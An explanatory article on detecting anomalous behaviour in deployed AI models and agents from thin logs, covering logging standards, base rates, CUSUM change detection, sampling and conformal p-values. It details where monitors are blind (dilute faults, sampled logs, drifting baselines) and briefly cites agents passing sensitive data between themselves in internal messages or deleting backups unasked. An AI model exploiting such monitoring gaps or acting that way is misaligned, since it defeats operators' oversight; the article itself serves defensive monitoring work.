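# Detecting anomalous behaviour in deployed AI systems from few logged signals

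## What counts as an anomaly and what gets logged

Anomaly detection means finding records that do not fit what normally happens or what ought to happen. Banks use it to catch card fraud, and security teams use it to catch intruders. For deployed AI systems, it means noticing that a chatbot, a classifier or an agent is misbehaving. An agent is a program in which a language model decides which tools to call, such as a search engine or a file editor, and acts on the results. The operator who runs the system, a customer who builds on it or an outside auditor may have to notice the misbehaviour, and few of them see more than a small part of what the system does.

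Suppose a company uses a language model to read suppliers' invoices. It sends each invoice through a programming interface (API) to a provider, whose model returns the supplier's name, the date and the total. A model as served by a particular provider through such an interface is called an *endpoint*. For every call, the company logs the time, the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and an error code if the call failed, but it doesn't keep the invoice or the reply. The accounts department then complains that some totals look wrong. The log for the past day shows 40,000 calls, hardly any errors, and an average reply length four tokens shorter than a week earlier. A change to the model could explain the shorter replies, but so could a batch of suppliers with short names.

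Logs like this one are common because standard tools collect roughly this information by default. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for what software should record about its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires an error type when a call fails and recommends token counts. Prompts, replies and system instructions are recorded only if the developer opts in.

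A *signal* is any recorded quantity that a detector can use, such as an error count or the name of a tool. *Metadata* are facts about a call other than its content, such as its time, duration or token count. An *execution record* is the log of an agent's whole run (model calls, tool calls, results, times and costs, or whatever part of these someone kept).

### Events, runs and lasting changes

The company might be looking for any of three things in its log. One is a single odd event, such as a call that returned 9,000 tokens when an invoice normally takes 60. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), the standard survey of the field, calls this a point anomaly. It adds that some events are odd only in context, such as a shopper spending $1,000 in a week in July when they normally spend that much only at Christmas.

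A run of ordinary steps can also be anomalous as a whole. An agent might read a customer list, compress a file and send an email every day, but doing these in sequence, with the list in the compressed file, may amount to a leak. A detector that examines each step separately will miss it. Chandola and colleagues call this a collective anomaly and give the example of a heart trace in which a low value, unremarkable in itself, persists for too long.

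The final target is a lasting change in the distribution of behaviour. Suppose the provider swaps the model and the share of replies with wrong totals rises from 1% to 3%. No single reply is enough to show this change, since the old model also made mistakes. The moment when a signal's distribution changes is called the *change point*. Finding it requires a steady sample from before and after, but no individual record is essential. To detect an odd run, the observer needs the steps of that run and something that links them.

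### Norms from data and norms from intent

An *anomaly* is behaviour that departs from a stated norm, which can come from past data or from a rule. With past data, the observer collects a record of normal behaviour, the *baseline*, and flags whatever falls far from it. With a rule, the observer specifies what the system should do, for example that the total must equal the sum of the lines, or that the agent must not write outside its project folder. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this distinction for computer security. It uses "anomaly detection" for treating anything unusual for a user or machine as suspect, and "policy detection" for deciding in advance what behaviour is undesirable. Here, *anomaly* covers what either approach detects.

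Comparing a system's behaviour with a baseline can't detect an error that has been there from the start. If the invoice model has left tax out of every total since deployment, the baseline includes that error. The first alarm will then come when the provider fixes the fault, because the corrected totals differ from the baseline.

Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, objects more generally to monitors that learn normal behaviour from data. Such a monitor models the process that produced the data, which the AI system under observation already does, so it adds no information about what people in a particular hospital or bank want from the system. Onnes therefore proposes that monitors work from prescriptions that people formulate separately. Onnes also warns against treating "unlikely" as "anomalous", because the probability of each outcome shrinks as the number of possible outcomes grows.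 Language models are an extreme case, since almost any particular 300-word reply, good or bad, has a tiny probability.

Baselines also become outdated because normal behaviour keeps changing. Axelsson pointed out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that if a system learns what is normal, an adversary can teach it to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

Rules have different weaknesses. Someone has to write them, and for some purposes nobody knows how. Onnes gives the example of a system for loan decisions, where it is unclear what "fair" would entail. A rule also catches only what its author foresaw, which is why security researchers suggested combining rules with comparisons to past data as early as 1988. Rules can also require data that a company doesn't keep. Checking that a total equals the sum of the lines, for example, requires both the reply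 and the invoice. A company that keeps only counts and codes can write a few crude rules, such as no reply above 500 tokens, but for anything subtler it has to rely on past data, despite the blind spots of that approach.

### The ladder of signals

The anomalies an observer can detect depend on the signals available. The easiest signal to collect is a few output tokens. An auditor with only public access to an endpoint can send the same short prompt every hour and record the first token or two of the reply. Some endpoints also return a token's *log probability* (logprob), the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token coming next. Since the prompt stays the same, a shift in the replies points to a change in the model or in how the provider serves it. However, these probes do not examine real traffic, so they cannot show that any customer received a bad answer.

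Metadata does cover real traffic. Token counts rise when an agent gets stuck in a loop, a burst of timeouts suggests an overloaded server, and the recorded stop reason shows whether a reply finished or hit the length limit. OpenTelemetry recommends logging both the model the customer requested and the model that answered, which would reveal a substitution if the server reports the name truthfully. But metadata doesn't reveal a wrong total in a fluent reply that is as long as the correct one.

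If a log records tool calls and their arguments, an observer can see what an agent did and what it acted on. Without the arguments, deleting a temporary folder looks the same as deleting a backup. The observer can also check rules about actions, such as a limit on payments. But the log still lacks the user's request, so the observer can't tell whether an agent deleted a backup because the user asked it to or on its own initiative.

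Full transcripts record information that a monitor needs and that the final answer can omit. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies of agents built on large language models (LLMs), Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) note that some behaviours are anomalous only relative to the intent of the task, so a monitor has to see the task to detect them. In one of the studies they review, agents passed sensitive information to each other in internal messages, and that information may not have appeared in the output.

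The highest level of logging records the model's internals, the numbers the network computes to produce each token. These might differ even when the text looks the same. Only whoever runs the model can record them, which excludes the invoice company and most auditors. Using them to raise an alarm also requires another detector with its own norm.

A higher rung can lack information that a lower one records. For example, a transcript without timestamps cannot reveal a slowdown. Wang and colleagues conclude that whether a log suffices depends on the intended analysis, not on the trace's size or number of fields.

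### How agents are logged

The same survey, which covers work published between 2024 and August 2026, classifies methods of agent logging by where they record, what they record and how. A method can record at the level of the *execution*, linking the events of one run; the *invocation*, meaning each call to a model or tool; or *communication*, meaning messages and handovers between agents or components. The recorded content falls into five classes: execution context (which agent was acting and in what state), inputs and results, runtime metadata, the agent's written reasoning, and permissions. Developers either build the recording into the agent's framework or intercept traffic at a boundary, such as a gateway that all tool calls pass through. AgentSight, an interception tool, monitors an agent's exchanges with the model and its effects on the operating system from outside the application.

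Wang and colleagues find that local activity is well documented, but the links between agents and components are less so. More methods log inputs, outputs and running costs than log reasoning and permissions. Recording inside the framework is the most common approach, and few methods combine it with interception at the boundary, although the two complement each other. Recording inside the framework shows which agent acted and in what context, while interception captures activity that the framework never reports.

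These gaps make some anomalies hard to detect. If every step in a run is ordinary, only the links between steps can show that the run is odd. A log without permissions can establish that an agent read the payroll file but not whether it was allowed to, which a reviewer must know to judge the action against a norm based on intent.

### Why logs are thin

Privacy accounts for much of the missing content. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded prompts and replies are likely to contain sensitive information about users. Its older *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* requires any tool that captures them to include a way to turn capture off. Even a model's developer can face limits on access. Anthropic's internal privacy controls have restricted its engineers' access to the conversations in which users ran into faults.

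The size of the data also limits what gets logged. Long prompts fill storage and slow the systems that collect them, and the current conventions advise against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. Short retention periods then remove some of what was logged. For example, a company that deletes its logs after thirty days cannot compare this December with last December.

When a third party hosts the model, the customer sees only what crosses the interface. Most of the other signals can't be logged, and the customer has to trust the host about them. The customer may not even know which provider is running the model. OpenTelemetry cautions that the provider named in a log may differ from the actual one, since several companies' models are reachable through the same interface.

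Sometimes users notice a problem, but the system logs too little to identify the cause. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) retell the case of Anthropic's Research system, in which a lead agent assigns searches to several other agents and combines their findings. Users reported that it missed information that was easy to find, but the team could not tell whether bad queries, a poor choice of sources or failing tools were to blame until it added tracing to the production system.

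The strongest reason for logging more is that, as Wang and colleagues stress, evidence a system doesn't record during a run cannot be faithfully recovered afterwards. Some tools reconstruct an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but the result is only an inference. It is also impossible to list in advance the fields that investigators will need after an unforeseen failure.

Every stored transcript can leak, however, and extra signals bring extra false alarms. Twenty independent signals that each trigger wrongly in 1% of hours will produce at least one false alarm in about 18% of hours. Wang and colleagues suggest looking for the smallest sufficient set of records by withholding one type at a time and checking which analyses get worse. They also suggest recording in more detail once something looks suspicious. The second idea is attractive for cost and privacy, but it works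 only if the fault changes the signals that are always recorded. At the invoice company, a wrong total of the usual length would never trigger the more detailed recording.

### Three forms of scarcity

"Too little data" can mean few kinds of signal, few observations of each, or few known examples. The invoice company has few kinds of signal, with only three or four facts about each of its 40,000 daily calls. An auditor who sends ten prompts a day and receives full logprobs has rich signals but few observations. A bank that stores complete transcripts of a new agent's first 5,000 runs, but has not yet confirmed an incident in any of them, lacks known examples of anomalies. On the agent's first day, it would also have lacked examples of normal behaviour. Chandola and colleagues list the shortage of labelled examples as a standing difficulty in the field. User complaints tend to be scarce in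 more than one way, since few people write in and those who do report only the problems they could see.

One of these remedies cannot replace another. Another year of token counts will not show that an output contains a wrong total, and full transcripts of ten runs probably won't include a fault that occurs in one run in 10,000. A lack of confirmed incidents mostly hurts testing, because a detector can run without them but nobody can tell how many anomalies it misses.

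### Delay, lead time and false alarms

A small example illustrates the measures of a detector. Each hour, the invoice company scores how far the average reply length is from the baseline and raises an alarm when the score exceeds 6. The provider swaps the model just after the 05:00 reading. At 10:00, the company pays a batch of invoices with wrong totals.

| Reading | 01:00 | 02:00 | 03:00 | 04:00 | 05:00 | 06:00 | 07:00 | 08:00 | 09:00 | 10:00 |
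|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | old | old | old | old | old | new | new | new | new | new |
| Score | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

The change point is at 05:00 and the alarm that matters comes at 08:00. *Detection delay*, the time from the start of the anomaly to the alarm, is three hours. *Lead time*, the time from the alarm to the failure or harm it warns of, is two hours. An alarm at 11:00 would have had a lead time of minus one hour.

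The alarm at 03:00 was false. The *false alarm rate* is how often the detector raises an alarm when nothing is wrong, per observation or per unit of time. Here it is one in five normal readings. It can also be expressed as the *average run length*, the mean number of observations between false alarms while behaviour is normal. With independent readings and a false alarm rate of 1% per reading, the average run length is 100 readings, or about four days of hourly checks.

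*AUC* measures how well the scores separate normal from anomalous cases before anyone picks a threshold. It is the chance that a random anomalous case scores above a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. The table has five normal and five anomalous readings, which makes 25 pairs. The anomalous reading is higher in all but two pairs, in which the anomalous 4 and 5 fall below the stray normal 7, so the AUC is 23/25, or 0.92. AUC does not depend on the order in which scores arrive. If the last five had arrived in reverse, it would still be 0.92, but the alarm would have come at 06:00.

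### Base rates

A detector can do well on all of these measures and still produce alarms that are nearly always wrong. This can happen when the *base rate*, the share of all runs or requests that are anomalous, is very low. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 99% of anomalies but also flags 1% of normal runs. In a million runs, it catches 99 of the 100 anomalies and raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 normal runs. Only about 1% of its 10,098 alarms are real. In general, with base rate *b*, catch rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*, the share of alarms that are real is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

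The argument in this form comes from Axelsson, who introduced it with a medical test that has these same numbers and then applied it to intrusion detection. He imagined a small computer installation with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the security officer would face 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be real. These figures are assumptions, but the conclusion is not sensitive to them. When anomalies are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false alarm rate, and a better catch rate changes it little.

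In the example of a million runs, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 for half the alarms to be real. The detector above has an AUC of about 0.99, but AUC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on the base rate.

An alarm that is right 1% of the time is still useful. It raises the chance that a run is anomalous a hundredfold, so a second, more resource-intensive check has to cover only 10,098 runs instead of a million. If people do the checking at five minutes a run, however, they will spend about 840 hours to find 99 anomalies. Axelsson doubted that people would keep this up. Drawing on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, he judged that most would stop trusting a device well before most of its alarms were false. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*,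 found that the field still had no clear understanding of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

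## Theory: how delay, false alarms and logging rate trade off

Axelsson's calculation applies to a detector that judges each request separately. When behaviour has changed permanently, a detector can instead add up weak evidence over many requests. The theory of *quickest change detection*, which grew out of factory quality control, covers how to do this so that an alarm comes as soon as possible after a change while false alarms stay rare. An operator can use it to estimate, before logging anything, how long a given fault would go unnoticed.

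In the basic setting, observations arrive one at a time. They come independently from one probability distribution, *f*₀, up to the change point and from another, *f*₁, afterwards. The textbook case assumes that the observer knows both distributions but not when the change occurs.

### The CUSUM rule

The standard detector is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". It relies on the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of an observation under the new behaviour divided by its probability under the old. The logarithm of this ratio is positive when the observation fits the new behaviour better and negative when it fits the old. The rule has four steps:

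1. Start with *W*(0) = 0.
2. When observation *x* arrives at time *t*, compute ln(*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)).
3. Set *W*(*t*) = max(0, *W*(*t* − 1) + ln(*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*))).
4. Raise an alarm if *W*(*t*) has reached the threshold *h*. Otherwise wait for the next observation.

Suppose the invoice company logs whether each request failed and wants to know if the error rate has risen from 1% to 2%. An error is twice as likely under the new rate, so it adds ln 2, or 0.69, to *W*. A success is slightly less likely (0.98 against 0.99), so it subtracts 0.01. About 68 successes cancel one error. While the true rate is 1%, errors come about 100 requests apart, so *W* keeps falling back to zero, but at 2% they come about 50 apart, so *W* climbs.

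Without the floor at zero, a month of normal behaviour would push the sum far below zero, and a new fault would have to offset that entire drop before it could trigger an alarm.

CUSUM improves on simpler rules by accumulating evidence across observations. The older Shewhart chart compares only the latest observation, or the latest batch, with a limit. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a noisy signal whose mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. The shift is too small to see in a plot of the raw data, but CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected it 60 observations after it happened. A threshold of 1 would have responded faster after the change, but it produced a false alarm at observation 112 on the same data.

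### What Page, Lorden and Moustakides showed

E. S. Page published CUSUM in 1954. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025), he evaluated it by the mean number of observations before an alarm, both when the process is normal (the average run length) and when it is faulty from the first observation. In a factory, the first mean measures the cost of needless stoppages and the second measures the amount of scrap. Page arrived at the rule by intuition and did not prove that it was the best one.

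Proving that requires a definition of "best", because no rule has the shortest delay for every possible change point. In 1971, Gary Lorden chose to judge each rule by its worst case, meaning its average delay for the change point and preceding data that make that delay longest. He showed that as γ grows, no rule with an average run length of at least γ can have a worst-case delay shorter than ln γ divided by a constant that measures how different the two distributions are. CUSUM with threshold *h* = ln γ achieves this bound.

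Lorden's result holds in the limit of very rare false alarms. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM solves Lorden's problem exactly for every γ, provided the threshold makes the average run length equal to γ. So if a company knows both distributions and its observations are independent, it can't improve on CUSUM by Lorden's measure.

### How long detection takes

The constant in Lorden's result is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* of the new distribution from the old. In words, it is the average log likelihood ratio per observation once behaviour has changed. As a formula, it is

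*D*(*f*₁‖*f*₀) = Σ *f*₁(*x*) ln(*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)),

summed over all possible observations *x*, with an integral in place of the sum for continuous signals. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Since it is also the average amount by which *W* rises per observation after the change, dividing the threshold by it gives the approximate time to an alarm:

detection delay ≈ ln(average run length) / *D*(*f*₁‖*f*₀).

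For a binary signal whose firing rate changes from *p* to *q*, the divergence is *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

Suppose the invoice company accepts one false alarm per 10,000 requests on average, so the numerator is ln 10,000, or 9.21. A rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% has a divergence of 0.0039, which gives a delay of about 2,350 requests. A rise from 1% to 10% has a divergence of 0.144, which gives a delay of about 64 requests. The detector therefore finds a rise nine times as large about 37 times as fast.

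At 40,000 requests a day, a run length of 10,000 means a false alarm every six hours. If the provider changes the model twice a year, practically every alarm will be false, which is Axelsson's problem again. But for lasting changes, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length. Raising the run length a hundredfold, to one false alarm in 25 days, lengthens the delay by only half, from 2,350 requests to about 3,530.

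These figures are first-order approximations, which are accurate only at very long run lengths. At a run length of 10,000, they overstate the delay because a threshold of ln 10,000 makes false alarms much rarer than the company asked for. Computing the averages directly, with the threshold lowered until the run length is 10,000, gives a delay of roughly 700 requests for the rise to 2% and 40 for the rise to 10%. The first-order figures are better for comparing signals than for predicting response times.

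A detector with a long average run length can still raise a false alarm early. Xie and colleagues note that the time to a false alarm is approximately exponentially distributed when the threshold is high. If the mean is 10,000 requests, the chance of a false alarm within the first 1,000 is therefore nearly 10%. In 1998, Tze Leung Lai proposed limiting the probability of a false alarm within any window of a given length instead, which is closer to what an operator with a weekly rota wants to know. A stricter guarantee would limit the probability of any false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

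### Logging only some requests

Now suppose the company logs a random tenth of its requests. An unlogged request provides no evidence. In *Non-Bayesian Quickest Detection with Stochastic Sample Right Constraints* (2013), which covers limits on sampling, a skipped observation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its logarithm is zero and *W* does not change.

If the company still wants one false alarm per 10,000 requests, that is now one per 1,000 logged requests, and the numerator falls to ln 1,000, or 6.91. Detecting the rise from 1% to 2% takes 1,765 logged requests, or about 17,650 requests in all. The delay is 7.5 times as long as with full logging, rather than ten times, because the detector makes fewer decisions and can use a lower threshold. Direct computation at this short run length gives shorter delays, about 2,450 requests with reduced logging and 700 with full logging, but reduced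 logging still takes longer.

For a simple signal, the company can avoid the loss by logging counts. A batch of *n* requests with *k* errors adds *k* ln(*q*/*p*) + (*n* − *k*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) to the sum, exactly as much as the requests would have added one by one. Logging these two counts every ten minutes therefore preserves nearly all the evidence about the error rate, but adds up to ten minutes of delay. Logging a random tenth of the individual records takes far more storage and preserves less of that evidence. Individual records are still useful for diagnosis and for finding faults that nobody thought to count.

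### Faults that touch a small share of traffic

Many faults affect only some requests, such as those that reach one server or are written in one language. If a fault affects a share *s* of traffic and raises the error rate within that share by *r*, the overall error rate rises by only δ = *sr*.

To see what this does to the delay, expand the two terms of the divergence for a small δ. The term for errors comes to about δ + δ²/(2*p*), and the term for successes to about −δ + δ²/(2(1 − *p*)). The two δs cancel, which leaves

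*D* ≈ δ²/(2*p*(1 − *p*)) = *s*²*r*²/(2*p*(1 − *p*)).

The delay therefore grows roughly with the inverse square of the share. Diluting a fault tenfold cuts the extra errors per request tenfold but doesn't reduce the random variation in ordinary errors. Averaging reduces that variation only with the square root of the number of requests, so the detector needs a hundred times as many requests.

The table gives first-order delays for a fault that raises the error rate from 1% to 10% in the requests it affects, at an average run length of 10,000.

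| Share of traffic affected | Overall error rate | Delay in requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 64 |
| 50% | 5.5% | 185 |
| 20% | 2.8% | 840 |
| 10% | 1.9% | 2,850 |
| 5% | 1.45% | 10,300 |

Halving the affected share of traffic from 100% to 50% roughly triples the detection delay. Halving it from 10% to 5% multiplies the delay by 3.6, close to the factor of four that the square law gives for small shares. In Anthropic's 2025 incident, the affected share was 0.8% at one point and 16% at another, a twentyfold difference that would change the delay by a factor of up to 400.

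The delay in the last row of the table can't be right, because it is longer than the run length. A detector that raises a false alarm every 10,000 requests on average will also raise some alarm within about 10,000 requests of the start of a faint fault. But that alarm is almost no evidence of the fault, because it would probably have come anyway. For a fault this dilute, the operator has to accept a much longer run length and a correspondingly long delay, or find a signal in which the fault is less dilute.

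Splitting the traffic can shorten the delay. Suppose the fault affects one of ten equally busy servers, and the company runs a separate CUSUM for each. To keep the total at one false alarm per 10,000 requests, each detector may raise one per 100,000 requests overall, which is one per 10,000 of its own. The detector on the faulty server needs about 64 of its own requests to detect the fault, so the delay is about 640 requests across all servers, instead of 2,850 without splitting. The company can do this only if its log records which server answered each request. That field may therefore be more useful than another measure of quality, even though it has no bearing on correctness. Splitting doesn't help if the fault is spread evenly over the servers.

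### Signals that almost never fire

The square law depends on a background of ordinary errors that hides the extra ones, and some signals have hardly any background. Suppose one reply in 100,000 normally contains characters from the wrong alphabet, and a fault raises this to one in 1,000. The divergence is 0.0036, and the first-order delay is about 2,550 requests. An error rate that doubles from 1% to 2% has almost the same delay, even though it adds ten errors per thousand requests and the fault adds only one odd reply. If a fault instead added one ordinary error per thousand requests, raising the error rate from 1% to 1.1%, the first-order delay would be about 188,000 requests.

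When *q* is much larger than *p*, the divergence is approximately *q*(ln(*q*/*p*) − 1). It is nearly proportional to *q*, so halving the affected share slightly more than doubles the delay instead of quadrupling it.

This case also shows how far off the first-order figure can be. A detector that raises an alarm the first time the odd characters appear has an average run length of 100,000 requests and an average delay of 1,000 requests. That delay is much shorter than the formula's 2,550, and the detector raises a tenth as many false alarms. At the invoice company, it would catch the fault in about 36 minutes.

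An operator who can keep only a few signals should therefore look for events that normal operation almost never produces and that likely faults would produce. For the invoice company, these might be a reply with no number in it, a total larger than any it has ever paid, or a supplier name that contains a line of program code. For an agent, they might be calls to a tool that the task never requires. Such events are rare, so logging all of them adds little to the log. The operator should not sample them, because a one-in-ten sample would miss nine out of ten. Average reply length is less useful than its popularity on dashboards suggests, because it changes with every new batch of suppliers.

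A serious limitation of rare-firing signals is that each responds to few kinds of fault, and a wrong total of a plausible size sets off none of the signals listed above. A broad signal such as the error rate is slower but responds to more kinds of fault, so a small set of signals should probably include both types. If two signals are independent, their divergences add up, so a second signal as informative as the first halves the delay, while one that nearly duplicates the first barely reduces it. It also takes many requests to establish that a rare-firing signal fires once in 100,000 requests rather than once in 20,000.

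### Skipping observations while nothing looks wrong

Random sampling is as likely to skip a request after three recent errors as after a day without any. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, proposed a version of CUSUM that skips observations only when the evidence points to normal behaviour. Their rule, DE-CuSum, lets *W* fall below zero. The detector then stops taking observations and adds a small constant μ to *W* for each one it skips, resuming when *W* is back at zero. The pause is therefore longer when *W* has fallen further. The alarm threshold works as before.

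The constant μ controls the share of observations the detector takes. In the long run before a change, this share is approximately μ/(μ + *D*(*f*₀‖*f*₁)), where *D*(*f*₀‖*f*₁) is the average amount by which an observation lowers the sum under normal behaviour. For the rise from 1% to 2%, *D*(*f*₀‖*f*₁) is 0.0031, so a μ of 0.00035 means reading about a tenth of requests. The detector would usually read one request, find it normal, and skip about thirty. When it read an error, *W* would jump to 0.69, and it would read every request until *W* fell below zero again.

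Banerjee and Veeravalli proved that DE-CuSum raises false alarms no more often than CUSUM with the same threshold, because its statistic is never higher on the same data. Its average delay exceeds CUSUM's by at most a constant, whatever the threshold, so the extra delay becomes a negligible share of the total delay as false alarms become rarer. For Lorden's worst case, they also had to limit how far *W* can fall, because otherwise a change might come at the start of an arbitrarily long pause.

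They then simulated a signal whose mean shifts by three-quarters of a standard deviation. Compared with using every observation, DE-CuSum took a little longer to detect the shift when it used half of them, and about six observations longer when it used a quarter. When both methods used half, DE-CuSum was considerably faster than a CUSUM that decided by coin toss which observations to skip.

However, the constant delay that DE-CuSum adds can be large for signals that fire rarely. After the error rate has risen to 2%, a detector that reads about one request in thirty needs 50 readings on average to find its first error, or about 1,500 requests. That is more than twice the 700 requests that full logging needs at a run length of 10,000. Because random sampling multiplies the whole delay while DE-CuSum adds a fixed amount, DE-CuSum has an advantage over random sampling mainly when the operator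 demands long run lengths.

It suits observations that require money or labour, such as an accountant checking a total by hand or an auditor paying for each prompt. It also makes precise Wang and colleagues' suggestion to record more detail once something looks suspicious. A related problem arises when a local component can inspect every request but may forward only some of them. *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks* (2015) considers sensors that may transmit only a limited amount. Strictly optimal rules are hard to find under such a limit, so the paper uses rules that become optimal as false alarms become rare.

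### Watching a few of many streams

An auditor may have 100 endpoints to watch but be able to send only one prompt a minute. If the auditor visits them in turn, each endpoint receives a prompt every 100 minutes, so a change that takes 64 prompts to detect will take about four and a half days. In that time the auditor will send 6,400 prompts, nearly all to endpoints that haven't changed.

The auditor can improve on this by staying with an endpoint while its *W* is above zero and moving on when it returns to zero. Most queries then go to endpoints that have recently given an odd answer. Most of the delay is the wait until the auditor reaches the changed endpoint and happens to get an answer that suggests a change. That wait still grows with the number of endpoints, and so does the number of false alarms unless the auditor raises the threshold.

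Lubenia and Banerjee (2026), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model*, study an observer who can run only one of several experiments at a time. For an auditor, the experiments might be different test prompts for the same endpoint. Their algorithm limits false alarms and the fraction of time each experiment may take up before the change. They prove that its worst-case average delay is the smallest possible, to first order, as false alarms become rare. The delay formula indicates that a prompt with four times the divergence needs a quarter as many repetitions, so it is worth up to four times the price per run.

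### When the new behaviour is unknown

The theory so far assumes that the company knows what the fault will look like, which it rarely does. If it tunes CUSUM to a rise from 1% to 2% and the error rate actually goes to 10%, the alarm comes after about 153 requests, to first order, instead of the 64 it would take if tuned to 10%. That delay is tolerable, but a change smaller than expected is a worse problem. An error adds 0.69 and a success subtracts 0.01, so *W* tends upwards only if the true rate is above about 1.44%. If the rate settles at 1.3%, *W* keeps falling back to zero, and an alarm comes only when chance produces a cluster of errors. If the rate drops, say because the provider has started to return made-up totals where it used to return errors, this CUSUM can't detect the change, and the company needs a second one for decreases.

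One remedy is to design the detector for the hardest case, the smallest change the company cares about, and accept that it will detect larger changes more slowly than a detector designed for them. Lubenia and Banerjee generalise this idea. For each experiment, they assume that the possible new distributions belong to a family with a *least favourable* member, which is the hardest to detect in a precise sense, and they design the algorithm for that member. The guarantee covers only changes inside the assumed family.

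Other methods try to learn the new distribution from the data. The generalised likelihood ratio method considers every possible change point and, for each one, uses the new distribution that best fits the later observations. Mixture methods take a weighted average over the possible new distributions. Xie and colleagues point out that neither method has a simple step-by-step update in general, so computation grows with the length of the record. Restricting the search to a recent window prevents this growth, and Lai proved in 1998 that a window-limited mixture CUSUM is still optimal in the limit of rare false alarms.

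Adaptive methods keep CUSUM's simple form and insert a running estimate. According to *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions* (2026), this is valid when the estimate used for an observation depends only on earlier ones. Otherwise the estimate would be fitted partly to the observation it is used to assess, and ordinary noise would look like evidence of change. Some versions restart the estimate whenever the statistic returns to zero, so that data from before the change don't contaminate it.

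That work still assumes that the old distribution is known. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) drops this assumption too, and uses a generalised likelihood ratio for the distributions before and after the change. Its analysis depends on the gap between the old and new means and on a window of observations from before the change. Xie and colleagues describe a detector that avoids modelling the distributions. It compares the latest block of observations with blocks from a reference record, using a general measure of distance between samples. This requires no guess about the fault, but the detector tests each block separately and so loses much of the benefit that CUSUM gets from accumulating evidence.

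### Dependent observations and a drifting baseline

Errors in running systems tend to come in bursts. When a server is overloaded, five requests in a row may time out, and CUSUM adds 0.69 for each as if they were independent evidence. Three such bursts close together add more than 10 and cross a threshold of 9.21, although nothing unusual has happened. A run length calculated for independent requests therefore greatly overstates the time between false alarms.

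Lai extended the theory to dependent data, as Tartakovsky and colleagues explain. The detector now uses the probability of each observation given all those before it. A fifth timeout in a row is then unsurprising under normal behaviour and adds little evidence of a change. The delay formula keeps the same form, with the long-run average of the conditional log ratios in place of the divergence, provided that this average converges. The company has to supply a model of how its errors cluster. If it doesn't have one, it can count each burst as one event, which discards some evidence but makes the events close to independent. It can also run the detector over old logs from quiet periods and raise the threshold until the observed rate of false alarms is acceptable.

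A drifting baseline is harder to handle because the drift is itself a change. If new suppliers with untidy invoices push the normal error rate from 1% to 1.5%, a CUSUM tuned to detect 2% climbs slowly and eventually raises an alarm, even though the model works as well as before. If the company can measure the cause of the drift, it can adjust the expected rate to match, for instance by setting a separate norm for each supplier or hour of the day. Quality engineers have long used control charts whose expected average depends on a second variable.

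Where the company can't, it may re-estimate the baseline from recent weeks. The new baseline absorbs harmless drift, but also any fault that grows slowly enough. A shorter estimation window absorbs more of both. If the two look alike in the signal, no threshold can separate them, but a comparison stream sometimes can. If the provider still offers an older, fixed version of the model, the company can send a small sample of invoices to both versions and monitor the difference in their error rates. Untidy invoices will usually raise both rates, whereas a fault in the current model raises only that model's rate. The company has to pay for each sampled invoice twice, and the method works only while the provider keeps the old version running.

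## Theory: what a short record of normal behaviour can support

CUSUM's guarantees assume that the observer knows each signal's distribution under normal behaviour, which nobody knows for a newly deployed system. Suppose the bank's new agent will soon complete 10,000 runs a day. The bank has transcripts of the agent's first 5,000 runs and no confirmed incident, and it wants an alarm with a known false alarm rate.

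### From scores to p-values

*One-class detection* learns from normal examples alone. An algorithm uses the baseline to produce a rule that scores a new run higher the less it resembles the baseline. The score can be as simple as the run's number of tool calls or its distance from the most similar baseline run. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that these algorithms do not supply a threshold that keeps false alarms to a stated rate.

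A *conformal p-value* provides one by ranking the new run against *n* normal runs that the algorithm has not learned from:

*p* = (1 + number of baseline scores at least as extreme) / (*n* + 1).

If the new run is normal, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. An alarm at *p* ≤ 0.05 therefore goes off for at most 5% of normal runs, whatever the distribution of the scores. This argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the baseline runs and the new run would be equally probable in any order. Independent runs from an unchanging source meet this condition.

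Suppose the bank ranks each new run against 19 normal runs, which made between 4 and 22 tool calls each. A new run that makes 31 calls exceeds them all, so *p* = 1/20 = 0.05. A run with 3,000 calls would get the same p-value, because 0.05 is the lowest possible with 19 normal runs unless the bank assumes something about the distribution beyond the scores it has seen. A threshold of 0.001 requires at least 999 normal runs, and at 10,000 runs a day even that threshold produces about ten false alarms daily.

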